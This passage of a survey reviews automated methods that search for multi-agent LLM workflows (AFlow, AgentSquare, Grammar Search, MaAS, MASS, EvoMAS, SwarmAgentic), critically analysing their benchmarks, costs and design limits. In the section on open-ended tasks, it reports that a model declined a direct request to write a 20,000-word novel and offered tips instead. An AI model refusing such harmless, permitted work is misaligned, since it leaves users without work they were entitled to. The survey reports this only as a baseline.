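Zhang and colleagues also argue that AFlow reaches the optimum in a finite number of rounds, provided that the meta agent always has some chance of proposing an improvement. The same is true of any random search that meets this condition. The argument gives no bound on the number of rounds, so it provides little evidence about how well a search of twenty rounds will do.

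### Choosing a parent

The selection rule mixes an even chance for every candidate with a chance that depends on the score:

P(i) = λ · 1/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of candidate i and s_max is the best score. The constant λ sets the weight given to choosing among the candidates with equal probability, and α sets how strongly score differences affect the choice. Zhang and colleagues give λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

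Take three workflows that score 80, 85 and 90. The exponents are 0.4 × (−10) = −4, 0.4 × (−5) = −2 and 0, which give weights of 0.018, 0.135 and 1. Dividing by their sum, 1.154, gives shares of 0.016, 0.117 and 0.867. Each share then counts for 80 percent, and each workflow gets a further 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 from the even chance. Everything changes if the scores are fractions, because the exponents shrink to −0.04, −0.02 and 0:

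| Score | Probability, scores out of 100 | Probability, scores out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.08 | 0.328 |
| 85 | 0.16 | 0.333 |
| 90 | 0.76 | 0.339 |

The search mostly builds on its best design if scores are percentages, but picks almost at random if they are fractions. Zhang and colleagues do not state which scale they use. Their logs store scores as fractions, but they probably intended percentages, since α would have almost no effect otherwise. The appendix swaps the constants, setting λ to 0.4 and α to 0.2, which gives selection probabilities of 0.19, 0.28 and 0.53 on the percentage scale.

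The MATH log provides a rough check. The best design appeared in round 5, and in the next fourteen rounds the search chose it as parent twice, in rounds 17 and 19. The expected number of choices is about six with the first pair of constants and the percentage scale, four or five with the swapped constants, and three or four if the choice were purely even. One run is not conclusive, but the search does not seem to have relied heavily on its best design.

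### Two searches, round by round

On GSM8K, the school maths set, the search climbed in four steps. Zhang and colleagues report these validation scores along the path to the best workflow:

| Modification | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Blank template | 85.9 |
| Add an Ensemble | 88.7 |
| Add a review step with Programmer | 91.6 |
| Tell the model to return a single number with no units or extra text | 93.3 |
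| Tell the model to check its reasoning at each step | 93.5 |

Other branches lowered accuracy. In round 5, the meta agent added a reviewer that changed answers without any reasoning of its own. In round 14, it added a step that rephrased the problem but focused too heavily on the word "discount". Both times, the tree let the search return to an earlier design and continue from there.

The climb overstates the improvement over a direct call. A single direct call to GPT-4o mini scores 92.7 on the GSM8K test set, so the blank template's 85.9 on validation is oddly low. The validation problems may have been harder, or the blank template may have returned answers that the scorer could not read. The gain from the formatting instruction suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The finished workflow beats a direct call by 0.8 points on the test set, and most of the search went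 into matching a direct call.

In the MATH search, round 2 added Programmer and a prompt telling the model to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the score rose from 48.7 to 52.4. The meta agent had not been told that the scorer checks for this format, but worked it out from the logs of failed problems. Round 8 started again from the blank template, used an Ensemble without the boxed format, and scored 43.4. Zhang and colleagues blame the drop partly on the removal of Programmer, but the blank template never had it. Their other explanation, the missing format, fits better.

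Some of the differences between rounds are probably noise. Three times the meta agent took the design from round 2 and proposed, in the same words, adding an Ensemble to pick the most consistent of several solutions. The three versions scored 52.8, 47.2 and 52.4. Their code and prompts must have differed in detail, and the resulting 5.6-point spread is larger than the entire gain from round 2 to the best design, which scored 55.1. Three other rounds scored zero, presumably because the code crashed. Zhang and colleagues describe no step for repairing a crash, whereas Meta Agent Search allows up to five repairs.

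The three best workflows stayed the same through rounds 10 to 13, and one more unchanged round would have triggered early stopping. This would have made little difference to the result, because no round beat round 5.

*BayesFlow* (2026), which samples many workflows instead of searching for a single best one, criticizes methods like AFlow for returning one high-scoring design with little diversity. The log supports this. Of the 17 modifications in rounds 2 to 18, 14 involve the Ensemble operator, and most of those propose another way to produce solutions for it to choose from. Using few operators and making one change at a time leads to steady progress, but it also keeps the search among similar designs.

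### The workflows that won

| Benchmark | Best workflow | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Five solutions, Ensemble, then Programmer | 7 to 9 |
| MATH | Programmer with a written-up answer, one detailed solution and two ordinary ones, then Ensemble | 6 to 8 |
| MBPP | Three programs, Ensemble, Test, and one last repair if the tests still fail | 4 to 8 |
| HotpotQA | Three answers, Ensemble, then a call that trims the answer to a bare name or phrase | 5 |

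MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems. All four workflows make several attempts and choose among them, much like CoT-SC. The first three add code execution, and the last adds answer formatting. A person could have written any of them in an afternoon, but would first have had to know which one to write.

The code also contains mistakes that a careful reader would catch. The GSM8K workflow labels Programmer a verification step, but it never compares the program's output with the Ensemble's choice. It returns the program's output unless that output is empty, and only then uses the Ensemble's choice. In Zhang and colleagues' listing, Programmer outputs "error" after three failed attempts. Because that output is not empty, the workflow would submit "error" and discard an Ensemble answer that may well have been right.

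A second MBPP workflow, which Zhang and colleagues liken to the hand-designed AlphaCodium, has a similar flaw. It asks the model to write extra test cases and adds them to the problem text. In the published listing, the Test operator runs only the public tests, so the new tests can influence a repair prompt but are never run on any code. As with the critiques in Hu and colleagues' ARC agent, a search that scores only accuracy does not penalize such an unnecessary step.

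The GSM8K workflow also sends the same prompt five times. At temperature 0, which the meta agent cannot raise, the answers differ little, so the Ensemble operator has few distinct answers to choose from. The MATH workflow varies its answers by using different prompts and code, which is a better approach under this restriction.

### Main results

Zhang and colleagues ran every method three times on the test sets with GPT-4o mini as executor and averaged the results. HumanEval is another set of short programming problems. MedPrompt combines three answers with five votes, and the multi-persona method has several personas debate the problem.

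| Benchmark | Direct call | Chain of thought | CoT-SC | Multi-persona debate | MedPrompt | Self-refine | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 74.4 | 78.0 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 88.6 | 91.6 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 69.8 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 90.0 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
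| MATH | 48.6 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 75.1 | 75.3 | 70.7 | 80.3 |

AFlow comes first on all six. The headline figure of 5.7 percent is a relative gain over CoT-SC, the best hand-made method on average, and amounts to 4.3 points. (The relative lead over Hu and colleagues' method, which scored below a direct call in these tests, is 19.5 percent.)

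AFlow beats the best hand-made method on each benchmark, by 9.8 points on MBPP, 5.4 on MATH and 4.3 on HotpotQA, but by only 3.1 on HumanEval, 1.8 on DROP and 0.7 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues report no margins of error. HumanEval has 164 problems, about 131 of them in the test set, so the lead there is about four problems. On DROP, which has 800 test questions, the standard error is around 1.4 points. The leads on HumanEval, DROP and GSM8K could be due to chance.

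MBPP and MATH together supply about 60 percent of the total gain. On both, the AFlow workflow can run code, while the hand-made baselines are prompting patterns with no code execution. On MBPP the workflow also gets a real test to run, because the benchmark has no separate public tests and Zhang and colleagues used the first test of each problem instead. On HotpotQA the score depends on overlap with a short reference answer, and Zhang and colleagues cite formatting as a cause of the gain. AFlow appears to reliably discover when a task rewards running code or giving short answers. These results don't show whether it arranges the calls better than a person would, since no baseline gives a single agent the same tools and formatting advice.

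### Other executors, and the cost

To test whether a workflow depends on the model that ran it during the search, Zhang and colleagues searched on HumanEval twice, once with GPT-4o mini as executor and once with DeepSeek-V2.5. They then ran both results on four models. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Executor at test time | Best hand-made method | Workflow found with GPT-4o mini | Workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 |
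|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.6 | 94.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.9 | 95.4 | 94.7 |

Seven of the eight combinations beat the best hand-made method, but on the two stronger models the leads are one or two problems out of 131, too small to show a real advantage. The workflow from the DeepSeek search does worse on GPT-4o mini than plain CoT-SC. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows, as Hu and colleagues' ARC agents also suggested. This makes it less likely that one can search once with a cheap model and keep the result when a better model arrives.

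The cost claim is also based on HumanEval. According to its abstract, AFlow lets smaller models outperform GPT-4o at 4.55 percent of its inference cost. At that cost, however, DeepSeek-V2.5 with the workflow found for GPT-4o mini only matches a direct call to GPT-4o, with both scoring 93.9 percent. The two combinations that beat GPT-4o cost 5.92 and 8.05 percent as much, and each solves about one more problem.

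Most of the saving comes from using a cheaper model. One pass over the test set with direct calls costs $0.64 on GPT-4o and $0.013 on DeepSeek-V2.5, about a fiftyfold difference. AFlow's workflow more than doubles the DeepSeek cost, to $0.029, but raises the score from 88.6 to 93.9, which is a good trade. The workflow looks better still against voting. On GPT-4o mini, it scores 3 points higher than CoT-SC and costs less than a third as much ($0.051 versus $0.179).

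None of these figures includes the cost of the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) provides an outside figure, from running AFlow as a baseline for another system. With the recommended settings of 20 rounds and five validation runs, one search cost about $44 and produced a workflow that drafts a solution, refines it and then verifies it. The task was not HumanEval, so combining the two costs gives only a rough estimate. If replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek and a workflow saves about $0.61 per 131 problems, a $44 search would pay for itself after some 9,500 problems. That is few for a company that handles thousands of similar requests a day, but too many for a one-off job. The $44 is also far below the $300 that Hu and colleagues spent on a typical search, although the models and tasks differ. *FlowSteer* (2026) notes that the search costs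 more as the workflow grows more complex. This follows from the loop, in which every extra call in a design runs five times on every validation problem.

### Tasks without a right answer

This search depends on a scorer that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on two open-ended tasks with GPT-4o as judge. GPT-4o scored each output out of 20, with up to five points each for relevance, quality, coherence and comparison with a reference answer. Three paid annotators scored the same outputs.

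The first task was to write a novel, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as both meta agent and executor. When asked directly, the model declined to write 20,000 words and offered tips on planning. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that writes an outline, then character profiles, then one chapter at a time, and it produced 27,000 words. The judge gave it 20 and the annotators 19.3, up from 12 and 2 for the first round. The cost per run rose from half a cent to 86 cents. A workflow is useful here because splitting a long text into chapters gets around the limit on the length of a single reply. However, the baseline was a refusal, so it was easy to beat.

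The second task was to propose research ideas, with GPT-4o mini as executor. The judge's scores varied little between rounds, from 17.6 to 19.7, while the annotators' scores ranged from 9.7 to 19.1, but both rated the same round best and the same round worst. The best workflow cost 23.5 cents per run, about 60 times as much as the first, which cost 0.4 cents. Both experiments report scores only on the questions that guided the search, one for the novel and ten for the ideas. They therefore show that AFlow can raise a judge's score on a given request, but not that the resulting workflow would do as well on a new one.

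## Narrower search spaces: fixed modules, grammars and prompts

AFlow's operators steer a search towards steps that work, but its meta agent still writes Python code around them, which sometimes crashes. Several groups restrict the search further, letting it swap ready-made modules, chain components by strict rules, or fill in a form. Like AFlow's developers, they expect a short search to do better when it is limited to good designs. They also argue that designs built by strict rules will nearly always run.

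### Swapping modules in one fixed agent

*AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) fixes the layout of a single agent and searches over its modules. The modules come from 16 published agents and fall into four types: planning, reasoning, tool use and memory. All modules of one type have the same inputs and outputs, so one agent's memory works with another's planner. The collection allows 1,050 combinations.

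Every agent runs the same loop. The planning module splits the task into sub-tasks, and the reasoning module solves them in turn. It can call the tool-use module for outside help and the memory module to store or recall observations. After an attempt, the planning module revises the plan using the feedback.

The search alternates between two moves:

1. *Evolution.* A model writes new modules as code after reading the existing ones and their scores. The program puts each new module into the current agent and tests it on the real task.
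2. *Recombination.* A model proposes agents that swap in other modules from the collection. Another model predicts their scores from the record of past tests, and the agent with the best prediction starts the next round.

Predicting a score costs about 0.025 percent as much as a full test. A full test of one chain-of-thought agent on ALFWorld, a set of household chores in a text world, costs about $60 with GPT-4o.

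Shang and colleagues tested six tasks, including web shopping, ALFWorld and TravelPlanner. These are averages of their GPT-4o scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| OPRO (prompts only) | 0.479 |
| Meta Agent Search | 0.539 |
| Best hand-made agent on each task | 0.582 |
| Random recombination of modules | 0.586 |
| AgentSquare without evolution | 0.607 |
| AgentSquare | 0.643 |

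The headline gain of 17.2 percent over the best human designs is relative and includes results with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o alone, the gain is about 11 percent, or 6 points, and on one task it is only half a point. The scores are reported without margins of error.

Random search over the modules matched the best hand-made agents and beat Meta Agent Search by almost 5 points, so much of AgentSquare's strength comes from its collection of modules. Shang and colleagues gave every search the same number of rounds, and they concede that Meta Agent Search might find better agents with more rounds.

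### Chains drawn from a grammar

Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar Search for Multi-Agent Systems*, remove the meta agent altogether. They cut chain of thought, CoT-SC, self-refine and debate into components and add one of their own, a critic loop that works on several answers in parallel. Each component takes in one answer or several, and puts out one or several. A grammar states which component may follow which. In simplified form:

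```
ONE  → one-to-one  |  one-to-one ONE   |  one-to-many MANY
MANY → many-to-one |  many-to-one ONE  |  many-to-many MANY
```

`ONE` stands for the rest of the chain when there is only one answer so far (or just the task), and `MANY` for the rest when there are several answers. The derivation of CoT-SC starts with `ONE` and expands it to `one-to-many MANY`. Five step-by-step solvers then fill the `one-to-many` slot, and a majority vote, which is a many-to-one component, replaces `MANY`. Every finished chain ends in a single answer. An extra rule stops the critic loop from coming first, when there would be no answer to criticise.

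The program draws chains at random, runs each one five times on about 160 validation problems, and keeps the best. Random draws rarely include some components, so the program picks the component it has tried least and redraws until a chain contains it. This raised the winners' average validation score only from 54.0 to 54.5. More sophisticated methods, including Monte Carlo tree search, did no better.

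The test scores below are percentages, with GPT-4o mini as the executor. AIME is a hard school mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Method | MATH (500 mixed) | MATH (hardest level) | AIME | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written debate | 79.8 | 65.8 | 10.4 | 44.6 | 67.4 | 53.6 |
| AFlow | 80.0 | 65.7 | 8.6 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 52.5 |
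| Meta Agent Search | 80.9 | 66.6 | 8.7 | 46.2 | 68.5 | 54.2 |
| Grammar Search | 81.4 | 67.2 | 11.1 | 46.6 | 68.4 | 55.0 |

Random search beats Meta Agent Search by 0.8 points on average, but almost two thirds of that lead comes from AIME, where the difference is about three problems out of 133, so the result is best read as a tie. That is still notable, because Meta Agent Search had a language model writing programs, while random search only drew chains from nine components. AFlow scored below hand-written debate in this comparison, but Singh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the meta agent for both model-driven searches, whereas the original AFlow experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

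The winning chain for MATH is the hand-written debate without its roles. It has five step-by-step solvers, a two-round debate and a call that merges the answers, for a total of 16 calls.

### A separate workflow for each question

AgentSquare, Grammar Search and AFlow each return one design for a whole benchmark. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) object in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* that a single design uses as many resources on easy arithmetic as on hard algebra. Their system, MaAS, uses a *supernet*, an idea from neural architecture search in which one large structure contains every candidate design. The MaAS supernet has up to four layers, and each layer can use any of seven operators: chain of thought, CoT-SC, self-refine, debate, a ranking ensemble, a test writer for code, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls. An eighth operator, early exit,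 ends the workflow.

For each question, a small controller network scores every operator based on the question and the operators already chosen. The program adds operators to the layer, highest score first, until their scores total more than 0.3, then moves to the next layer.

To train the controller, the program samples four workflows per question and gives each a weight:

mₖ = pₖ / Σp − λ · cₖ / Σc

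Here pₖ is the workflow's chance of giving the right answer, cₖ is its cost in tokens, and λ is between 0.001 and 0.01. Training makes workflows with higher weights more likely. Suppose all four workflows are right and their costs are 1, 1, 2 and 4. With λ = 0.01, their weights are 0.249, 0.249, 0.248 and 0.245, so the cheaper ones are weighted slightly higher. If the most expensive one is wrong, its weight drops to −0.005 and the others rise to about 0.33. Accuracy therefore affects the weights most, and cost decides between workflows that are equally accurate. The small effect of the cost term adds up over many questions. Without it, the cost per MATH question rose by half and accuracy barely changed.

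MaAS also rewrites its operators. A model reads the results, criticises an operator in words, and changes its prompt, temperature or internal steps.

With GPT-4o mini, MaAS averaged 83.6 percent on five maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 82.3 percent for AFlow. On MATH, HumanEval and MBPP, MaAS solved two or three more problems than AFlow on each. Its lower cost is a better argument for it than its accuracy. On MATH, training MaAS cost $3.38, compared with $22.50 for AFlow's search, and running the test set once cost $0.42, compared with $1.66.

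Zhang, Niu and colleagues also ran AFlow with a weak meta agent, GPT-4o mini. In its original tests, which used a stronger meta agent, AFlow scored 56.2 on MATH, compared with 51.8 for MaAS, and it also scored higher on the other three shared benchmarks. The comparison is loose because the two papers also report different scores for direct calls to the model.

The larger gap is on GAIA, a set of assistant questions that need web browsing and file reading. MaAS scored 20.7 percent, AFlow 8.0 percent and the best hand-made system 16.6 percent. MaAS probably benefits from choosing a workflow for each question, because the questions vary so much, and from its ReAct operator, which can search the web. AFlow's published operators don't include web search.

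### Prompts first, then links

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, ask which parts of a design are worth searching. Their analysis found that prompts and *topology*, the links between agents, both play critical roles. Their method, MASS, comes from Google and handles them in three stages:

1. Improve the prompts of each building block on its own.
2. Search for the best links among the improved blocks.
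3. Tune the prompts again, now for the whole workflow.

Each stage starts from the results of the one before. This order makes sense because a search that begins with the links may reject a good arrangement when one critic's prompt is badly worded. Working in stages also replaces one huge space of prompts and links with three smaller ones. Zhou and colleagues report that the resulting systems beat a range of alternatives by a substantial margin.

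An experiment on MaAS supports the emphasis on prompts. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues stopped the system from rewriting its operators, its MATH score fell from 51.8 to 48.2. A direct call scores 46.3, so MaAS lost about two thirds of its gain over that baseline. The rewriting also changes temperature and internal steps, so prompts may not account for the whole drop. Changing prompts alone was not enough in the AgentSquare tests, where agents also need memory and tools. OPRO, which changes only prompts, did worst of all the searches there.

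### Filling in a form instead of writing code

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMAS*, let a model change nearly everything about a team of agents, but only by editing a structured file. A simplified one looks like this:

```yaml
agents:
  solver:  {model: claude-3.5-sonnet, prompt: "Solve step by step.", tools: [python]}
  checker: {model: qwen3-235b, prompt: "Check the solution.", tools: [python]}
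topology:
  solver: [checker]     # the solver reports to the checker
```

A fixed program reads the file, creates the agents and passes text along the links. The model never writes the code that runs the team. EvoMAS searches afresh for each task, in four steps:

1. The meta agent picks designs from a pool and adapts them to the task. The pool starts with hand-written designs such as debate and majority voting.
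2. The program runs them, and a language model grades the results without seeing the right answer.
3. For three rounds, the meta agent makes a new design. Four times in five it reads the log of the best design, names the main failure and changes one kind of setting: prompts, models, tools or links. Otherwise it combines two designs, taking all the links from one and mixing the agents' settings.
4. The best design goes into the pool, and a summary of what helped goes into a memory for later tasks.

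BBEH, a set of 23 hard reasoning tasks, was one of the tests. EvoMAS scored 58.7 percent there, while the best rival, EvoAgent, scored 48.2. The results on SWE-bench Verified, 500 human-checked software bugs, show where the gain comes from:

| System | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|
| EvoMAS, choosing among three models | 63.8 |
| EvoMAS, only Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.4 |
| Single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 56.4 |
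| EvoAgent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 53.3 |
| MetaGPT (a hand-designed software team), Qwen3-Coder-480B | 43.8 |

The evolved team beats the best single agent by 4 points when both use the same model, and mixing models adds another 3.4 points. The hand-designed team does much worse than a single agent.

To achieve these gains, EvoMAS uses 28.9 million tokens per bug, about twelve times as many as the single agent. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let the single agent keep trying until it had used as many tokens as EvoMAS, EvoMAS scored 79.1 percent and the single agent 71.4 percent. However, one passage in their appendix gives 72.2 percent for what seems to be the same EvoMAS setup, which would leave almost no lead.

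The hand-written designs in the pool have 7 to 19 agents, while evolved designs typically have 3 to 5. Step 3 cannot add or remove agents, so the shrinking presumably happens in step 1. On a sample of BBEH, EvoMAS scored 33.5 percent with an empty pool and 49.1 percent with three hand-written designs, but the score fell to 44.1 percent when the researchers added a fourth, a 14-agent hierarchy.

Prompts matter most here too. On BBEH, about half of the successful changes were to prompts, 31 percent to the choice of model and 18 percent to the links. In the same tests, ARG-Designer (2025), which searches only over links among ready-made roles, beat a single agent by 2 to 3 points with two models but lost by 2 points with a third.

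### How often generated code fails to run

One argument for forms and grammars is that their designs fail less often. Singh and colleagues found that 23 percent of the designs from Meta Agent Search crashed or scored zero, while every chain from their grammar worked. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested MAS-GPT, a model trained to write a whole multi-agent program in one go. Its programs ran in 71.5 percent of cases on BBEH, compared with 98.9 percent for EvoMAS, and in only 1.2 percent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs.

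How much broken programs matter depends on when the design happens. A search that tries thirty programs can have seven fail and still return a good one. Broken programs also waste little money because they stop early. In Singh and colleagues' figures, a working design from Meta Agent Search cost $10.25 to produce and test, and a broken one cost $1.21. The average attempt therefore cost $8.17, slightly less than the $8.37 for Grammar Search. MAS-GPT and similar methods write only one program for each task, so a crash means a wrong answer.

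Two details complicate the comparison with MAS-GPT. If EvoMAS produces an invalid file, it falls back on the parent design, so the mistake does not count as a failed run. MAS-GPT also had to write for the researchers' own framework, which was probably unlike the code it was trained on.

Crashes also explain only part of the difference in accuracy. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet running the agents, MAS-GPT scored 18.9 percent on BBEH. If its broken programs had run and done as well as the others, it would have scored roughly 26 percent, still below the 33.2 percent of a single agent and the 44.5 percent of EvoMAS with that model.

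### What the narrow spaces leave out

Each restriction rules out some sensible workflows:

| Method | Restriction | A workflow it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSquare | Planning always comes first | Look things up, then write the first plan |
| Grammar Search | Every component returns complete answers | Split a calculation into parts for different solvers |
| MaAS | No links back to earlier layers | Return a failed solution to an earlier layer |
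| MASS | Searches only prompts and links | Give the checker a stronger model |
| EvoMAS | Links between agents cannot form a loop | Pass code between a solver and a tester until the tests pass |

Take a request for a three-day trip on a tight budget. A sensible agent would check flight prices first, learn that only the Saturday flight is affordable, and then divide up the days. In Python this takes two lines:

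```python
prices = search(task)
plan = planner(task, prices)
```

AgentSquare's planning module receives only the task and any feedback from an earlier attempt, and only the reasoning module can request tools. The first plan therefore depends on what the model learned about flights in training. The planning module can receive real prices only after the agent has acted on that plan.

EvoMAS cannot represent the solver, critic and reviser loop, one of the simplest multi-agent designs, as separate agents. A designer could line up five critics and five revisers in a row, but all of them would run even if the first critic approved. Grammar Search has a different limit. One of the best designs that EvoMAS found for long calculations gives each variable to a separate solver and then combines the results. Grammar Search could not find this design, because each solver returns a partial result rather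 than a complete answer.

A person can widen any of these spaces by adding a component or relaxing a rule, but must first notice what the space leaves out. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model could extend their grammar instead.

Singh and colleagues' results give little sign that search over free code overtakes the narrower searches at the usual scale, though in principle a long enough search should. Meta Agent Search found its best design, on average, in the third of thirty rounds, and its programs grew longer after that without getting better.

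## Generating a system from the task description alone

Fixed modules, operators and grammars help most on tasks that people have already studied, such as school maths, which has a known stock of solvers, critics and votes. Planning a family trip has no such stock, and the choices of transport, hotels that accept children, and restaurants affect one another and must fit a fixed budget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *SwarmAgentic* that templates do harm on such open-ended tasks because they settle the team's structure before anyone has looked at the task. Their system, released in June 2025, starts with only a task description and a scoring rule. A language model writes the roles and the workflow, then revises both.

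They also argue that a search should improve roles and collaboration together. A new budget checker is useless until some step calls it, and a new checking step needs a role with suitable instructions. EvoAgent rewrites its agents but doesn't change how they work together.

### Particle swarm optimisation

SwarmAgentic adapts particle swarm optimisation, which the social psychologist James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995. The method grew out of simulations of flocking birds. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles. A particle's position *x* is the candidate itself, and its velocity *v* is the size and direction of its next move. Each particle remembers the best position it has found, *p*, and the whole swarm shares the best position that any particle has found, *g*. In every round each particle applies two equations:

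v_new = ω·v + c₁·r₁·(p − x) + c₂·r₂·(g − x)

x_new = x + v_new

The first term keeps the particle moving in its old direction, the second pulls it towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the best position the swarm has found. The constants ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each term. The program draws r₁ and r₂ at random between 0 and 1 in every round so that particles don't all move in the same way.

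Suppose a bakery uses the method to find the best oven temperature for its bread. One particle is at 180 °C and last moved up by 10. Its own best temperature is 190 and the swarm's best is 200. With ω = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6:

v_new = 0.7 × 10 + 1.5 × 0.4 × (190 − 180) + 1.5 × 0.6 × (200 − 180) = 7 + 6 + 18 = 31

x_new = 180 + 31 = 211

The particle overshoots the best known temperature by 11 degrees, which is useful because the true best may be above 200. If the loaf at 211 scores higher, 211 becomes the swarm's best and the other particles turn towards it. The method needs only the scores, not a formula that relates temperature to quality, but it does not guarantee the best answer.

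### Replacing the arithmetic with model calls

Nobody can subtract one list of roles from another, so SwarmAgentic replaces each piece of arithmetic with a call to a language model:

| Ordinary method | SwarmAgentic |
|---|---|
| Position *x* | A written team description: roles and workflow steps |
| Velocity *v* | A written plan of changes to that team |
| ω·v (keep moving the same way) | A call finds which earlier changes failed and proposes others |
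| c₁·r₁·(p − x) | A call compares the team with its own best version and proposes changes |
| c₂·r₂·(g − x) | A call compares the team with the swarm's best team and proposes changes |
| Adding the three terms | A call merges the three sets of advice into one plan |
| x + v | A call rewrites the team description according to the plan |

Each role has a name, a responsibility and a *policy*, which is a list of instructions for doing the job. Each workflow step names one role, its inputs and its expected output. A simplified position and velocity for a travel team could look like this:

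```yaml
position:
  roles:
    Hotel Planner:   {job: "Choose hotels", policy: "Match the dates."}
    Plan Writer:     {job: "Write the itinerary", policy: "Cover every day."}
  workflow:
    - Hotel Planner: task -> hotel list
    - Plan Writer:   hotel list -> itinerary

velocity:
  - modify role Hotel Planner: also check each hotel's minimum stay
  - add role Budget Checker, and a step for it before Plan Writer
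```

The method only loosely resembles ordinary particle swarm optimization. In practice it is an evolutionary search with three kinds of written advice. A particle's old velocity normally gives it momentum, but here it serves as a record of mistakes to avoid. Zhang, Lin and colleagues keep the constants and random factors in their equations, but none of their published prompts contains a weight, so a user cannot raise a number to make the swarm's best count for more than past failures. The randomness comes from the model's sampling.

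*Large Language Models as Particle Swarm Optimizers* (2025) had used a written prompt as the velocity two months earlier, for optimisation problems in general. *Heterogeneous Swarms* (2025) uses numerical velocities instead. It represents the links between models as a matrix, updates the matrix with ordinary particle swarm optimisation, and then converts it into a graph of which model passes text to which. *AgentPSO* (2026) applies written velocities to the skills of individual agents and, unlike SwarmAgentic, uses the previous velocity as one input to the new one.

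### One round of the search

1. *Create the teams.* The model writes five teams at different temperatures. Low temperatures give conventional teams and high ones give unusual teams. The prompt asks for narrow, specialised roles and for a last role that assembles the final answer.
2. *Run and score them.* Another call turns each description into a Python program. The program runs on the training tasks, and the scoring rule grades the results.
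3. *Find the flaws.* One call explains why the team failed. The next traces the failure to a flaw of a listed type: a missing or redundant role, a vague policy, a missing or redundant step, insufficient input, or an unsuitable output.
4. *Update the records.* A team that beats its own best version, or the best in the swarm, replaces it.
5. *Collect advice.* For each flaw, the model reviews which changes in the last plan failed to fix it, what the team's own best version did better, and what the swarm's best team did better.
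6. *Write the plan.* A call merges the advice into a list of permitted operations, such as adding a role, changing a policy, or moving or deleting a step.
7. *Rewrite the team.* A call applies the plan, and the process returns to step 2.

In the first round there is no history, so the plan relies on the flaws alone. After ten rounds, the search has scored 55 team versions and returns the swarm's best team. If each prompt runs once per team, each team needs nine meta agent calls per round, which comes to about 450 calls across all teams over the whole search, not counting initialization. Meta Agent Search makes at most 240 calls. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use the cheap GPT-4o mini for these calls.

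In this procedure, a workflow is a list of steps, and none of the permitted operations adds a loop or a branch. The four finished programs that Zhang, Lin and colleagues publish all run from top to bottom, so a reviewer agent can comment on a draft but cannot send it back. *MetaAgent* (2025), another system that designs a team from a general task description, avoids this limit by having the model write a finite-state machine. Each state names an agent and its instructions, and written conditions determine which state comes next, which can be an earlier one if the work needs redoing.

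### The search on TravelPlanner

A TravelPlanner itinerary passes only if it satisfies every constraint, down to the minimum hotel stay and the travellers' tastes in food. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report three improvements during the search:

| Change to the team | Success rate on training queries |
|---|---|
| A new Quality Assurance Specialist, and a step that verifies the accommodation | 11% |
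| A dedicated verifier for the budget and the travellers' preferences | 22% |
| The Quality Assurance Specialist must explicitly enforce the budget | 33% |

An appendix traces three changes of this kind to the three sources of advice. The last role in the swarm's best team had an instruction to review the whole plan, and the model turned that instruction into a separate role, the Quality Assurance Specialist. The accommodation check came from comparing the team with its own best version, and the appendix lists it as a separate, second improvement.

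The budget rule came from past failures. An earlier plan told the specialist to review all outputs for consistency and completeness, but the budget errors continued. The prompt forbids the model to reword a failed change, yet it then proposed a checklist to ensure that all outputs are accurate and complete, which is nearly the same instruction. The model added the explicit instruction to stay within the budget only when it rewrote the team.

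The training set had only nine queries, so the three success rates correspond to one, two and three solved queries. A team that solves one query in nine on average would solve three or more about 7 percent of the time. With 55 versions to score, the search could easily have produced such a result by luck. On 180 other queries, the finished team solved 32.2 percent with GPT-4o as executor, compared with 8.9 percent for Meta Agent Search's best agent. This makes the final success rate believable, but nine queries are too few to determine which change produced it. The result also depends on the executor, since SwarmAgentic solved only 3.3 percent with GPT-3.5.

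The finished program has six roles and makes eight calls. A transport planner goes first, followed by three accommodation steps, the restaurants, the attractions, the quality check and the final write-up. The Quality Assurance Specialist, which is supposed to enforce the budget, receives the accommodation, restaurant and attraction plans but not the transport schedule, so it can't reliably add up the cost of a trip. It also runs before the last role writes the itinerary, and nothing checks the itinerary itself. The dedicated verifier from the second improvement is not a separate role in this program.

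### What the ablations show

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 20 creative-writing tasks, in which the system must turn unordered key points into several coherent paragraphs. A language model graded each text from 1 to 10:

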